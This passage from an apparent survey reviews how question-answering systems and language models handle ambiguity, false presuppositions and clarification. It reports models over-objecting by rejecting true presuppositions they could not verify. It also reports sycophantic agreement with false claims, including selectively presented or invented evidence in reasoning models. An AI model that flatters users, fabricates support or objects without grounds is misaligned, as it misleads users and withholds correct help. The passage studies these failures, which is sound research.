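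According to Wen and colleagues, a 2025 survey by Tanjim and colleagues similarly divides the ways language models deal with ambiguity into rewriting the query, generating a long answer and asking a clarifying question, and argues that agents should choose among them based on their trade-offs. An assistant that rewrites the query is in effect stating an assumption if it shows the user the new version, and guessing silently if it doesn't.

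Wen and colleagues tested deep research agents under four conditions. In three of them, reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it detected no gap, possibly because the agents detected mainly the harder gaps. The scores measure how well each report met the original need, so the result suggests that the agents' guesses were often poor. It can't show whether stating the assumptions would have helped users correct them, because no user had a chance to read them and object.

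### Where the guess comes from

All these methods except the purely literal answer depend on the assistant's idea of what the user wants. That idea comes partly from the words of the request and partly from defaults, the context and, in some assistants, a stored record of the user.

Defaults are what the assistant assumes when nothing suggests an unusual case, and users rely on them. Joshi and colleagues note that when someone describes a familiar kind of situation and leaves out a standard part of it, listeners assume that the part was there. A user who asks how long to boil an egg expects the assistant to assume a hen's egg, an ordinary pan and water that boils at about 100 degrees. Defaults fail in unusual cases, and users often don't know that their case is unusual. In La Paz, some 3,600 metres above sea level, water boils at a much lower temperature and the egg takes longer. A user who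 has just moved there may not know that altitude matters, so they have no reason to mention it.

A language model's defaults come from its training and may not match those of the person asking. Wen and colleagues removed details from complete research questions and traced where AI agents then got their search terms. A smaller share came from the user's question, and in most cases a larger share was absent from the question, the earlier searches and the documents the agent had found, which suggests that the agents were drawing on their training. Their reports covered less of what the full question had asked for, most clearly when the missing detail was a technical term or a limit such as a period or place. The cited sources still supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the citations could easily miss that the report answered a different question.

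Context, which includes the earlier conversation, the documents at hand and the circumstances in which the user is asking, lets people be brief. One caller to HAM-ANS asked about several station wagons and then returned to a vehicle from the start of the conversation with "By the way, the light-colored truck". "By the way" signalled that the topic was changing. Users don't always give such a signal. Someone who has spent an hour with an assistant on an article about Georgian wine may suddenly ask for the capital of Georgia to help a child with homework on the US states. Tbilisi looks so obvious from the conversation that the assistant is less likely to mention Atlanta than if the question had come without context.

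An assistant that remembers users between conversations can spare them from repeating that they are vegetarian or that they write British English. But the stored information may be out of date, or it may include a one-time request recorded as a lasting preference. Someone who once asked for vegetarian recipes because a friend was coming to dinner may usually eat meat. People also ask on behalf of others. A teacher who asks for an explanation for a class of ten-year-olds wants it pitched at the children's level, not the level the assistant has on record for the teacher.

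Mistakes based on the assistant's memory of earlier conversations are particularly hard for the user to notice. A user can predict the ordinary defaults and has just seen the current conversation, but probably doesn't remember what they told the assistant months ago. If they ask for good restaurants near the station and get five vegetarian ones, they may conclude that the area has no other good restaurants. Joshi and colleagues wanted speakers to prevent this kind of false conclusion from silence, and the assistant can do so with one sentence: "I've only included vegetarian places, because you asked for those last time."

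## Questions that rest on a false belief

The assistant that offers only vegetarian restaurants may be relying on outdated information about the user. Users also have false beliefs, which they often assume in a request without stating them.

Suppose the office worker asks, "How long does the shared drive keep files in its recycle bin?" The question takes for granted, or *presupposes*, that the drive has a recycle bin. If it doesn't, the question contains a *false presupposition*, and no direct answer can be right. "Thirty days" would be untrue and would also confirm the worker's belief that deleted files are recoverable.

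A *misconception* is a wrong belief about how things are classed or related, such as the belief that the shared drive is part of the laptop. A question can come from a misconception without presupposing anything false. For example, a worker might ask, "How do I delete everything from before 2024 on the shared drive?" An assistant can answer this correctly, but if the worker wants more space on the laptop, they have an *invalid plan*, meaning steps that will not achieve the goal. An assistant can look for a false presupposition in the question itself, but it can recognise an invalid plan only if it knows or guesses the user's goal.

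### When a search finds nothing

In the 1970s, most programs that answered English questions from a database gave only the direct answer. *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (Kaplan, 1978) illustrates the result with an invented exchange. Someone asks which students got an F in a certain course in spring 1977 and gets an empty list. They then ask whether anyone failed (no) and how many people passed (zero). The program doesn't tell them that the course wasn't offered that term until they ask whether it was, which Kaplan called *stonewalling*.

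Kaplan argued that people normally ask a question only if they think more than one answer is possible. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" makes sense only if the asker thinks Sandy took them, since otherwise the asker would already know the answer is no. Kaplan called such a belief a *presumption*, which he defined as something that all the direct answers, or all but one, imply. Presuppositions are therefore one kind of presumption. If Sandy never took the prelims, "no" is still a correct answer, though it suggests that Sandy failed.

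Kaplan's program CO-OP looked for false presumptions by checking the parts of a failed query:

1. It turned the question into a graph of the sets that the user had mentioned and the relations between them. "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" gave a chain that ran from students to Fs to courses to linguistics.
2. It ran the whole query. If the database returned anything, CO-OP answered and checked no further.
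3. If nothing came back, it ran each connected part of the graph as a smaller query. This example has nine such parts, from "students" to "Fs in linguistics courses".
4. It reported the smallest part that came back empty.

If the database has no linguistics courses, it also has no students who got an F in one. CO-OP reports that the courses are missing, so the user also learns why there are no students to list.

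Kaplan ran CO-OP on a working database of research projects at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. In his sample session, the head of a computer science department is looking for money and asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage. CO-OP replies, "I don't know of any projects in mass storage." The user then asks who sponsors research in computer science, and CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of anyone who does. The direct answer to both questions would have been "none," but the replies also correct the user's beliefs that there are projects in mass storage and that someone sponsors computer science research.

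The method needed only the database and a dictionary, so it could be used for another subject without new subject-specific rules. It also added no delay when a query succeeded. Kaplan's *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* followed in 1982. But because CO-OP checked only after an empty result, a mistaken question that returned some records got an ordinary answer. Later in the session, for example, the user asks for "the contact" at NASA headquarters. There is one for each project, and CO-OP lists them all without pointing out the mistake. The mistake did no harm here because the list contained what the user needed.

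### Questions that can never have an answer

A search can return nothing because the database currently has no matching records or because its structure doesn't allow them. In *Failures in Natural Language Systems* (1980), Mays used the question "Which faculty take courses?" In his university database, faculty teach courses and students take them, so no record added later could answer the question. A reply of "none" could lead the user to ask again next term. Mays pointed out that a database's contents may change by the hour, but its structure usually stays the same for months or years.

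Mays's program consulted a map of which kinds of thing could stand in which relations. When it found no "take" relation between faculty and courses, it changed one part of the false belief at a time to find a related true statement. Keeping "faculty" and "courses" led to "teach", and keeping "take" and "courses" led to "students". The program could then reply that it didn't believe faculty could take courses, but that faculty teach them and students take them. Mays thought that pointing out the error was rarely enough, because the user also had to learn how to ask a question that would work.

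He described other questions that would need a richer map. A user might ask for the average social security number, which a computer can calculate but is meaningless. Another might ask where an enemy ship is when the last report of its position is too old to be useful. To flag these problems, a program would need information about what the numbers stand for or how quickly position reports go out of date.

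The map shows only what the database's designers allowed for. At many real universities a lecturer can enrol in a colleague's course, and a user who knew of such a case would be right to distrust the reply.

### Explaining where the mistake came from

Mays's reply could become long when the subject was complicated, and McCoy (1988), in *Reasoning on a Highlighted User Model to Respond to Misconceptions*, worried that much of it would not interest the user. She studied transcripts of people correcting one another, and of people talking to what they thought was a computer. When a misconception mattered to the conversation, the person correcting it typically denied the false belief, stated the true one, and gave a justification that addressed the likely source of the mistake.

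In McCoy's main example, a user says, "I thought whales were fish." Her program, ROMPER, replies that they are mammals. It acknowledges that whales have fins and live in water, which may have misled the user, then explains that they breathe through lungs and feed their young with milk. If the conversation has just been about sharks, ROMPER instead mentions that whales resemble sharks. It chooses between these replies by searching a record of the user's beliefs for a similarity that could explain the error. If it finds none, it only denies the belief and gives the correct one.

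The earlier conversation can also affect which alternative a correction should suggest. Suppose an investor asks about the penalty for cashing in a Treasury bill early, when Treasury bills have no such penalty. If the investor has been asking for something short-term in small amounts, McCoy's reply includes the question "Were you thinking of Money Market Certificates?" If the investor has stressed safety and wants something from the government, the question is about Treasury bonds instead. In both cases, the correction ends with a clarifying question because correcting the false belief doesn't show which investment the user meant.

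McCoy assumed that the program already had an accurate record of the user's beliefs, and her work didn't cover how to get one. A language model has to infer those beliefs from the conversation, so it can easily correct a false belief that the user never held.

### Plans that will not work

An answerer can correct every false belief in a question and still let the user go ahead with a useless plan. Joshi and colleagues' adviser therefore had to consider the student's goal. Allen's plan-inference rules assumed that the user and the answerer have identical beliefs, which made such plans hard to represent. Pollack criticised this assumption in her dissertation, *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering*.

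Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986) treats a plan as a state of mind. Roughly, a person has a plan if they intend to take certain steps, believe they can take them, and believe the steps will bring about the goal. These beliefs don't have to be true. Someone who intends to phone the hospital to ask how Kathy is feeling has a plan, even if Kathy went home yesterday.

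Her main example is a user who says they want to stop Tom from reading their mail file, and asks how to set the file so that only faculty can read it. The right reply depends on where the answerer's beliefs differ from the user's:

- If the plan will work, the reply gives the command.
- If the system has no such setting, the reply says so. It may suggest moving the file to a password-protected directory, which would keep Tom out.
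- If the setting exists but won't stop Tom, the reply gives the command and warns that he will still have access.
- If the setting doesn't exist and wouldn't have stopped Tom anyway, the reply explains both problems.

The warning also has to fit the user's mistake. Suppose Tom can still read the file because he is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to system managers. A user who knows this rule but not Tom's job only needs to be told that he is the system manager, while one who knows his job but not the rule needs to be told about the exception. Pollack's program, SPIRIT, represented a rule as two actions and the conditions under which one brings about the other. It could represent a user who knew the full rule but was wrong about a fact, or one whose version of the rule was missing a condition.

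Sometimes neither supposition makes sense of the request. If both people know that Tom is on the faculty, allowing faculty to read the file obviously won't keep him out, and the answerer can't see why the user thinks it would. Pollack called such a query *incoherent*. Her other example is a person who wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on their head. She thought "Huh?" was a perfectly reasonable reply. An answerer can correct a plan only after making some sense of it, so here they have to ask a question first.

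SPIRIT handled only a few examples about computer mail. In *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, Konolige and Pollack later developed a way to state explicitly why one guess about a person's plan should be preferred to another. *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent* reports that in transcripts of natural dialogue, a single helpful reply typically combines several acts, such as answering the question, identifying a misconception, and describing and justifying another course of action.

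McCoy and Pollack both assumed that when the program and the user disagreed, the program was right. Pollack found this reasonable for a system that answers questions about a fixed subject, but wrote that more general conversational systems would have to drop this assumption. Language-model assistants are general conversational systems, and they can be wrong about almost any subject.

### Do language models challenge false presuppositions?

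Two 2023 collections of real questions became standard tests of how models handle false presuppositions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes both. *(QA)²* contains search-engine queries such as "Where was the Titanic built Southampton", although the ship was built in Belfast. CREPE contains questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them have a false presupposition. Even models trained for the task had trouble finding and refuting false presuppositions.

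A model may accept a false presupposition because it lacks the relevant fact or because it has the fact but fails to use it. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, designed a test to distinguish these explanations. They took the positions of four German parties from an official voting-advice tool for the 2024 European elections. For each position, they asked the models directly whether the party held it and whether it held the opposite, three times each. Then they asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the party was in favour of something it opposed. They wrote 882 of these in German, collected three responses to each from three models, and had seven people classify the responses.

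OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted the false presupposition in loaded questions in 41.4% of its responses and rejected it in 38.1%; the rest were unclear. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, accepted it in 64.1%. Llama-3-8B was most often vague, and rejected it in 20.7%. Missing knowledge explains only some of this. Even where GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the presupposition in all three responses for only about 53% of the loaded questions. It also did better on direct questions when the right answer was yes (89.5%) than when it was no (63.6%), which suggests a general tendency to agree.

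The three models all date from 2024. Many newer assistants use *reasoning models*, which generate intermediate steps before answering and could check what a question assumes during those steps. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this on models available in December 2025. They collected roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and presented each in five forms of increasing insistence. For a false claim such as "vitamin C cures colds", these would range from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. A language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral, and its judgements closely matched those of human annotators.

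With reasoning, overall accuracy rose by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model, but the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims. These failure rates are averages over all five forms, including the neutral question, which presupposes nothing, and they include noncommittal responses. When the request was a demand for an article, the failure rate was 37 to 70%.

The separate results for true and false claims are more informative than the overall gain. The table shows the percentage of accurate responses first without reasoning and then with it. For GPT-5 Mini, the first figure is for the minimal reasoning setting.

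| Model | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64 → 75 | 45 → 58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 77 → 70 | 55 → 67 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80 → 77 | 60 → 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74 → 74 | 63 → 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 → 83 | 72 → 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 → 86 | 69 → 74 |

GPT-OSS became better at both rejecting false claims and accepting true ones. Qwen 3 8B became better at rejecting false claims but worse at accepting true ones, so part of its gain may come from disagreeing more often.

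Reasoning sometimes made a wrong answer more elaborate. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed uncertainty, and in most of those, a small error in gathering evidence carried through to a confident conclusion. In 43%, the model presented evidence selectively, left out evidence against the claim or misstated facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always after a request to write something supporting the claim.

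### The cost of checking every premise

These experiments mostly give a model credit for objecting, so a program that called every question mistaken would score 100% on questions with false presuppositions. Lachenmaier and colleagues also collected responses to questions with true presuppositions but didn't analyse them, so their rejection rates can't show whether a model objected only when it should.

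Wang and colleagues compared several ways of handling false presuppositions on four test sets, using four open-weight models of around 8 billion parameters and Google's larger Gemini 3 Flash. One common method, which resembles CO-OP, has a model list a question's presuppositions, check each one, and then write a reply based on the results. Another has the model judge whether the question contains a false assumption. An even simpler method lets the model answer with no mention of false assumptions.

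In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones. The weak point was the fact-checking. Even when Wang and colleagues gave the checkers correctly identified presuppositions and asked only whether each was true, Gemini with web search recognised 96% of the false ones in questions about cancer but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler questions about well-known people and works, it recognised about 94% of the false ones and accepted about 76% of the true ones. CO-OP avoided much of this problem because it searched for a mistake only after a query had failed. A language model almost always produces some answer, so it rarely has a failed query to signal a mistake.

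The checker's instructions probably made things worse, because they required a one-word answer, "true" or "false", and left no way to report uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found that the checkers tended to reject whatever they couldn't verify.

How much this matters depends on how often users' questions have false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from a public log of chatbot conversations and found about 13% that did, compared with 25% in CREPE and up to 100% in some artificial test sets. They then weighted their results accordingly:

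expected score = 0.13 × score on mistaken questions + 0.87 × score on ordinary questions

With these weights, one point lost on ordinary questions cancels nearly seven points gained on ones that rest on a false belief. Letting the model answer directly scored best. If Gemini's better pair of rates held in general, it would object correctly to about 12 of every 100 user questions and wrongly to about 21.

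The 13% is a rough estimate. With a sample of 100, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 21%, and Wang and colleagues expect false presuppositions to be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where users know less. The formula also counts every question equally. An unnecessary objection to a question about a film briefly irritates the user, but accepting a false belief about a drug could injure someone. An assistant should therefore be quicker to check presuppositions about drugs than about films. The results show only that a poor checker shouldn't run on every question, not that checking is useless.

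### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that it explains part of their results, since a presupposition reveals what the user believes and a model may assume the user wants agreement. When they changed only how the user phrased a claim, agreement rose with the user's insistence whether the claim was true or false, as sycophancy would produce. However, the two most insistent forms also asked for an article supporting the claim, so a model that agreed may have been following that instruction as much as trying to please the user.

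People also accept what a speaker takes for granted, but for better reasons. When a friend mentions "my sister's wedding", the listener accepts that there is a sister and that she is getting married. Linguists call this *accommodation*, and conversation would be tedious without it. People also avoid contradicting each other to spare embarrassment. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models have picked up these habits from human conversation but cannot judge when a correction is worth the awkwardness.

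A model trained to question its users' false beliefs may still accept the same errors from documents and search results. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note to trivia questions saying that a verified source gave a certain wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note reversed between 45 and 88% of the answers that had been correct. For most of the models, it had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. In three open-weight models, the researchers could suppress much of the deference to sources with far less effect on deference to users, and vice versa. In these tests a source or user openly endorsed the wrong answer, so the results may not apply to false beliefs that a question takes for granted.

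Disagreeing more often is not enough, because a model that objects to true and false presuppositions alike has replaced one bias with another. Users who receive enough mistaken corrections will probably start ignoring the correct ones.

### When to correct, ask or answer anyway

Many errors don't affect what the user needs. CO-OP was right to list all the contacts at NASA without correcting the user's use of "the". For the Titanic question, "In Belfast, though it sailed from Southampton" gives the answer and clears up the likely confusion, so there is no reason to ask which ship the user meant.

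An assistant should correct a false belief first when a direct answer would confirm it and the user may act on it. If someone asks which antibiotic clears up a cold fastest, the assistant should first say that antibiotics don't work on colds. The user's goal is clear enough that the assistant can then suggest what does relieve the symptoms. Likewise, the assistant should tell the worker who asks about the recycle bin that the drive doesn't have one, and describe any other way to recover a deleted file.

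Asking the user a question makes sense when correcting the false belief leaves several possible intents open. The investor who asks about the penalty on a Treasury bill might have confused it with either of two other investments, or might want to buy one after learning that there is no penalty. If the earlier conversation doesn't show which, the assistant can correct the error and ask. It also has to ask when it can't work out how the request is supposed to serve the user's goal, as with the headstand. Someone who wants an article arguing that vitamin C cures colds may believe it, or may know it's false and be preparing for a debate. The assistant could find out by asking what the article is for.

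Cases are harder when the assistant doesn't know whether the belief is false. Lachenmaier and colleagues argue that a model should signal when it can't verify a presupposition. Kaplan required respondents to correct only the presumptions they knew to be wrong. Kaplan's standard suits most conversations better, because users constantly mention facts about their own lives that an assistant can't check. Lachenmaier and colleagues' standard makes sense when the unverified belief would change the advice and a mistake would be serious. The assistant can then include the doubt in its answer: "If your doctor has confirmed that it's the slow-release version, don't crush the tablets."

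A model's information may also be older than the user's. Suppose an employee asks how to claim a travel allowance that their company introduced last week. The assistant shouldn't say the allowance doesn't exist just because it wasn't in the training data. It should search the company's current policies and, if it finds nothing, say so and ask where the employee heard about the allowance.

When a plan is invalid, the timing of the correction also matters. Pollack's answerer could give the user the command and the warning together, because the user still had to type the command and could decide not to. An agent that can run the command itself has to warn the user before running it. The worker who wants to free space on the laptop needs to hear that the backups are on a company server before the agent deletes them.

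## How people ask for clarification, and how models differ

A *clarification request* is any utterance that signals trouble with what someone has said and invites the speaker to resolve it. One example is Pollack's "Huh?", the reply to a baffling question about standing on one's head. People have many other ways to ask for clarification, and most tell the speaker more about the problem. Linguists have counted these requests in everyday talk, travel bookings and building games, and their counts provide a rough standard for judging language models.

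### What counts as a clarification request

*A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) adapts a test for distinguishing clarification requests from ordinary follow-up questions. The test checks whether the question could follow an acknowledgement such as "OK." When Lara says there are only two people in the class, Matthew replies, "Two people?" This is a clarification request, because "OK. Two people?" would sound odd. When a sergeant reports an accident, the lieutenant can ask "Who is hurt?" or "OK. Who is hurt?" equally well. The lieutenant has understood the report and wants to know more, so this is an ordinary follow-up question.

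"OK" may mean only "I heard you", so the test sometimes needs a stronger acknowledgement. Someone following directions on a map might say, "OK. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" and still be asking for clarification. After "OK, I did it," the same question would have to be about the next step. By this stricter test, "Do I take the stairs up or down?" is a clarification request, although researchers have traditionally treated such questions as ordinary ones. Many of the questions an assistant needs to ask are of this kind, because it understands the words of a request but lacks a detail it needs to carry it out.

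A correction, such as "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", differs from a clarification request because it gives the right version instead of asking for it. Confirmation questions are harder to distinguish from clarification requests. A travel agent who asks "The fifth of February?" is unsure what the customer meant, so the question is a clarification request that includes a guess. A builder who places a block and asks "Like that?" wants to know whether the finished work is right, and may have had no trouble understanding the instruction.

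### Grounding and repair

*Grounding* is how speakers establish that they have understood each other. In Clark and Schaefer's 1989 account, one person presents an utterance and the other gives some evidence of having understood it before they move on. That evidence can be a nod, an "I see" or a sensible next action, whereas a clarification request is evidence of a problem in understanding.

Clark later divided understanding into four levels, which Benotti and Blackburn illustrate with Anna asking Barny to sit down. Barny has to attend to her, hear the words, recognise what she means and take up her proposal. If he sits down, Anna can infer that he managed the first three levels too. But if she asks in Spanish and he only repeats the word back, she knows he heard it but can't tell whether he understood it.

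Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) studied how people deal with trouble in conversation, which they called *repair*, and distinguished who starts a repair from who completes it. A hearer who asks for clarification starts the repair, and the speaker completes it. A user who has to correct an assistant by writing "I meant JavaScript" both starts and completes the repair.

Asking takes effort, and so does being explicit enough that nobody has to ask. According to the principle of *least collaborative effort* (discussed in Clark and Brennan, 1991), partners in a conversation try to keep their combined effort low. *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2023) applies the idea to instructions. Someone may reasonably leave out details if spelling them all out would take more effort than answering a question. The person following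 the instruction should ask when the answer is likely to justify the effort of asking. On this view, the office worker who types "Delete the old backups" is being reasonable, as long as the hearer is prepared to ask when necessary.

### The forms that requests take

Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, looked for clarification requests in about 150,000 words of the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts and transcripts. They took a stretch of 200 turns from each of 59 transcripts and sorted the requests into eight forms. The percentages give each form's share of the requests:

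- A conventional phrase, such as "Eh?" or "Pardon?" (31%).
- A repeated fragment, such as Matthew's "Two people?" (29%).
- A fresh sentence that spells out the problem, such as "What do you mean?" (14%).
- A bare question word. Sarah tells Leon that "she's taken", and he asks, "Who?" (13%).
- A repeated sentence. Someone says he phoned a man, and the listener asks, "You phoned him?" (5%).
- A suggested ending for an unfinished sentence. Sandy trails off after "enchiladas or", and Katriane offers, "Tacos?" (4%).
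- A repeated sentence with a question word in it, such as "He's what?" (4%).
- A repetition that stops before the unclear word. Laura asks for some toast, and Jan says, "Some?" (under 1%).

The same form of clarification request can have several meanings. In one transcript, George mentions "spunyarn", and a listener asks, "Spunyarn?" George confirms the word. The listener then asks what it is, and George says it is like tarred rope. Purver and colleagues took this to mean that the first question was already about the meaning and George had misread it. Rodríguez and Schlangen (2004), in *Form, Intonation and Function of Clarification Requests in German task-oriented spoken dialogues*, thought it just as likely that the listener first checked the word and then asked about its meaning. The transcript doesn't show which reading is right. Purver and colleagues classified 47% of all the requests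 as checking what the speaker was saying or asking, 35% as checking which words the speaker had used, and 15% as asking what a word or phrase referred to.

Some clarification requests help the speaker more than others. "Eh?" leaves the speaker to guess what went wrong, "Who?" narrows the problem to a person, and "Emma?" also offers an answer to accept or reject. Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) compared repair in twelve languages and found that people choose the most specific request they can, as the principle of least collaborative effort would predict. A specific request takes the hearer a little more thought but saves the speaker from repeating everything.

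### Why people ask

Rodríguez and Schlangen used Clark's levels to sort requests by cause, simplifying the scheme in Schlangen (2004), *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue*. They studied 22 German conversations in which one person told another how to build a model plane. Rieser and Moore (2005), in *Implications for Generating Clarification Requests in Task-oriented Dialogues*, extended the scheme and applied it to 31 telephone calls in which people from a university speech research group booked real trips with an experienced travel agent. The table shows the share of requests in each collection that had each main cause.

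| Cause | Example | Model plane | Travel calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sure the other person is there | "Are you there?" | none | 4% |
| Did not hear | "Pardon?" | 12% | 31% |
| Cannot tell which thing a phrase refers to | "Which square?" | 24% | 40% |
| Cannot tell what a pointing word refers to | "Where is 'there'?" | 27% | one case |
| Cannot see or accept the purpose | "Why?" | 22% | 8% |

Only one clarification request in each collection was about an unknown word, as in "What's a double torx?" Most of the others had several possible causes or, in the travel calls, were about a surprising fact or a detail such as whether a price was per day.

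The setting explains much of the difference. The plane builders could see the same objects, so they used words like "there" and sometimes had to ask where "there" was. The travellers had only a telephone line, often a poor one. Schlangen and Fernández tested the effect of sound directly in *Speaking through a noisy channel* by replacing about 10% of one person's speech with noise. The other person then made more requests of a form that researchers had already linked to mishearing. An assistant can't mishear typed messages, so nearly a third of the requests in the travel calls have no counterpart in typed conversations. It can still be unclear what a phrase refers to or what a request is for.

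When people working on a task need clarification, they usually ask their partner to confirm a guess. If a customer says he will return on "Thursday the fifth", the agent asks, "The fifth of February?" Confirming a guess accounted for 73.5% of clarification requests in the travel calls and 62% in the plane conversations, but only 47% in the British material. Requests for repetition were about twice as common in the British material as in the travel calls. Rieser and Moore conclude that people working on a task are more cautious, because they check even when they have a good idea of the answer. These checks also take little effort to answer, since a yes or no is usually enough. But the settings differ in other ways too. The British recordings were poor quality and often had several speakers, which may explain why 17% of requests there got no response, compared with 6% in the travel calls.

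### Requests that are not questions in form

Rodríguez and Schlangen classified 72% of the requests in the plane conversations as declarative, meaning that they lacked the word order of a question. This category includes fragments such as "on top of it?" as well as full statements. Intonation didn't mark most of the requests as questions either, since 62% ended with a falling tone. In the travel calls, 65% were declarative, but about three-quarters of all requests ended with a rising tone.

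Typed requests look more like questions. Madureira and Schlangen studied CoDraw, a game in which a "teller" describes a clip-art scene to a "drawer", who has to rebuild it from separate pictures without seeing the original. The players type messages of up to 140 characters, and the teller may look at the drawer's picture once. Two annotators marked the drawers' messages that asked for more information about an instruction.

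Madureira and Schlangen (2023) labelled the form of these requests in *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?* The most common form was a yes-or-no question, such as "is she standing?" Questions with a word like "which" or "how" were second, and questions that offered a choice were third. Some drawers instead used statements or instructions, such as "i don't see a baseball available" or "describe the boy please". An assistant can also ask for clarification with a statement, such as "I can't find a folder called Old". Counting only question marks would miss that request and wrongly include a closing "Would you like anything else?"

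The next table compares the collections. The figures for British conversation are Rieser and Moore's, because Purver and colleagues counted sentences instead of turns.

| Collection | Size | Requests | Share | Commonest forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British conversation | about 10,600 turns | 418 | 3.9% of turns | Phrases like "Eh?", repeated fragments |
| German model plane | 3,962 turns | 230 | 5.8% of turns | Fragments, mostly rewording what was said |
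| Travel calls | 2,098 turns | 98 | 4.6% of turns | Fragments offering a guess |
| CoDraw | 77,502 drawer messages | 8,807 | 11.4% of drawer messages | Yes-or-no questions |

CoDraw seems to stand out only because its figure leaves out the teller's messages. Each drawer message is paired with one from the teller, so counting both lowers the share to about 5.7%, almost the same as for the model plane.

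Games varied widely around this average. In 59% of them the drawer never asked for clarification, while in the rest almost a quarter of the drawer's messages did so. Madureira and Schlangen trained a neural network to predict when a drawer would ask. It scored 0.35 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.11 and perfect prediction scores 1. Hiding the drawer's earlier messages from the network made its predictions much worse, but hiding the teller's made almost no difference. The network apparently relied on the drawer's earlier behavior and hardly at all on how clear the teller had been. Some drawers may simply ask more than others, and if so, there is no single human habit for an assistant to copy.

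### Ambiguous words and missing details in Minecraft

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, put models into conversations that people had already had. In these conversations, an "architect" told a "builder" how to build a target structure of coloured Minecraft blocks that only the architect could see. The researchers combined two earlier sets of annotations for 100 of these dialogues. One marked 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions. The other marked words and phrases with more than one possible referent, such as "the red end" of a row with red at both ends, and the researchers used 40 of these phrases.

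The human builders almost never asked about the ambiguities. Only one of the 40 cases had a clarification question nearby. Often the ambiguity did no harm, as in "that's perfect", where it makes little difference exactly what "that" refers to. Sometimes it caused trouble. One architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one", and the builder guessed wrong. After the architect said "not the one you just placed", the builder fixed it and asked, "like that?"

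Builders did ask about missing details, such as "what color blocks?" and "how should they be oriented". Some anticipated the next instruction, asking whether they were going to repeat the pattern on the other side. People asked when a request left out details but guessed when its wording was ambiguous.

The models received each conversation up to one of the marked points and had to reply. Sixteen of the ambiguous phrases referred to objects in the game. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, asked a relevant question about five of these, and the human builders asked about none. The older Llama 2 also asked about none at first. It asked about one when the researchers told it to reason step by step, and about three when they also gave it a worked example in which the builder asks a question. No model acted first and then asked "like that?", as the human builders tended to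 do.

The comparison favours the models, because their instructions required a question if anything was potentially unclear, and the answer format had a space for one. Llama 3.3 produced 383 questions for 440 marked points, so it apparently asked at most of them. This shows that models can often ask a sensible question when told to look for problems, but it is weak evidence of how often they would ask without that instruction. Madge and colleagues also conclude that models ask less than people about uncertainty in the task, but they support this with examples rather than a separate count.

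The paper suggests that reasoning makes models ask more questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, asked 354, compared with 276 for plain Llama 2. But the paper also counts the Llama 3 models as reasoning models, although Meta didn't train them as such, and the small Llama 3.2 asked only 278. Model size could explain part of the difference.

### How often models ask in ordinary use

Shaikh and other researchers reported in 2024 that language models do little grounding in conversation. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) then examined logs of real use. Two of its collections, WildChat and Bing Chat, record people talking to OpenAI's models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and on ten dialogues from each collection its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three of the researchers.

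| | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| User turns that correct the assistant | 18% | 3% |
| User turns that reword the request | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant turns that say more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

The paper's best-known result is that models are three times less likely than people to initiate clarification. That figure comes from comparing the models with their users, who receive long answers that can confuse them. People who played the assistant initiated clarification as rarely as the models did, so the result doesn't show that models ask less than people would in the same role.

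The other rows show a larger difference. Users corrected the models six times as often as they corrected the human assistants. This may be partly because MultiWOZ conversations cover a narrow range of enquiries and bookings, whereas people ask chatbots for anything, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that the collections are hard to compare directly. The human assistants also seem to have prevented some misunderstandings by asking questions that the researchers count as follow-ups. If an assistant hears "I need a hotel" and asks "In what price range?", the question counts as a follow-up because the assistant has understood the words, but it also asks for a detail missing from the request. The researchers themselves often disagreed at first about which questions were clarifications and which were follow-ups. For an assistant, the gap in follow-ups probably matters more.

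Models mostly answered at length instead of asking for clarification, and in nearly half their turns they gave more than the user had asked for. Some users gave up on the conversation. Among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous half hour.

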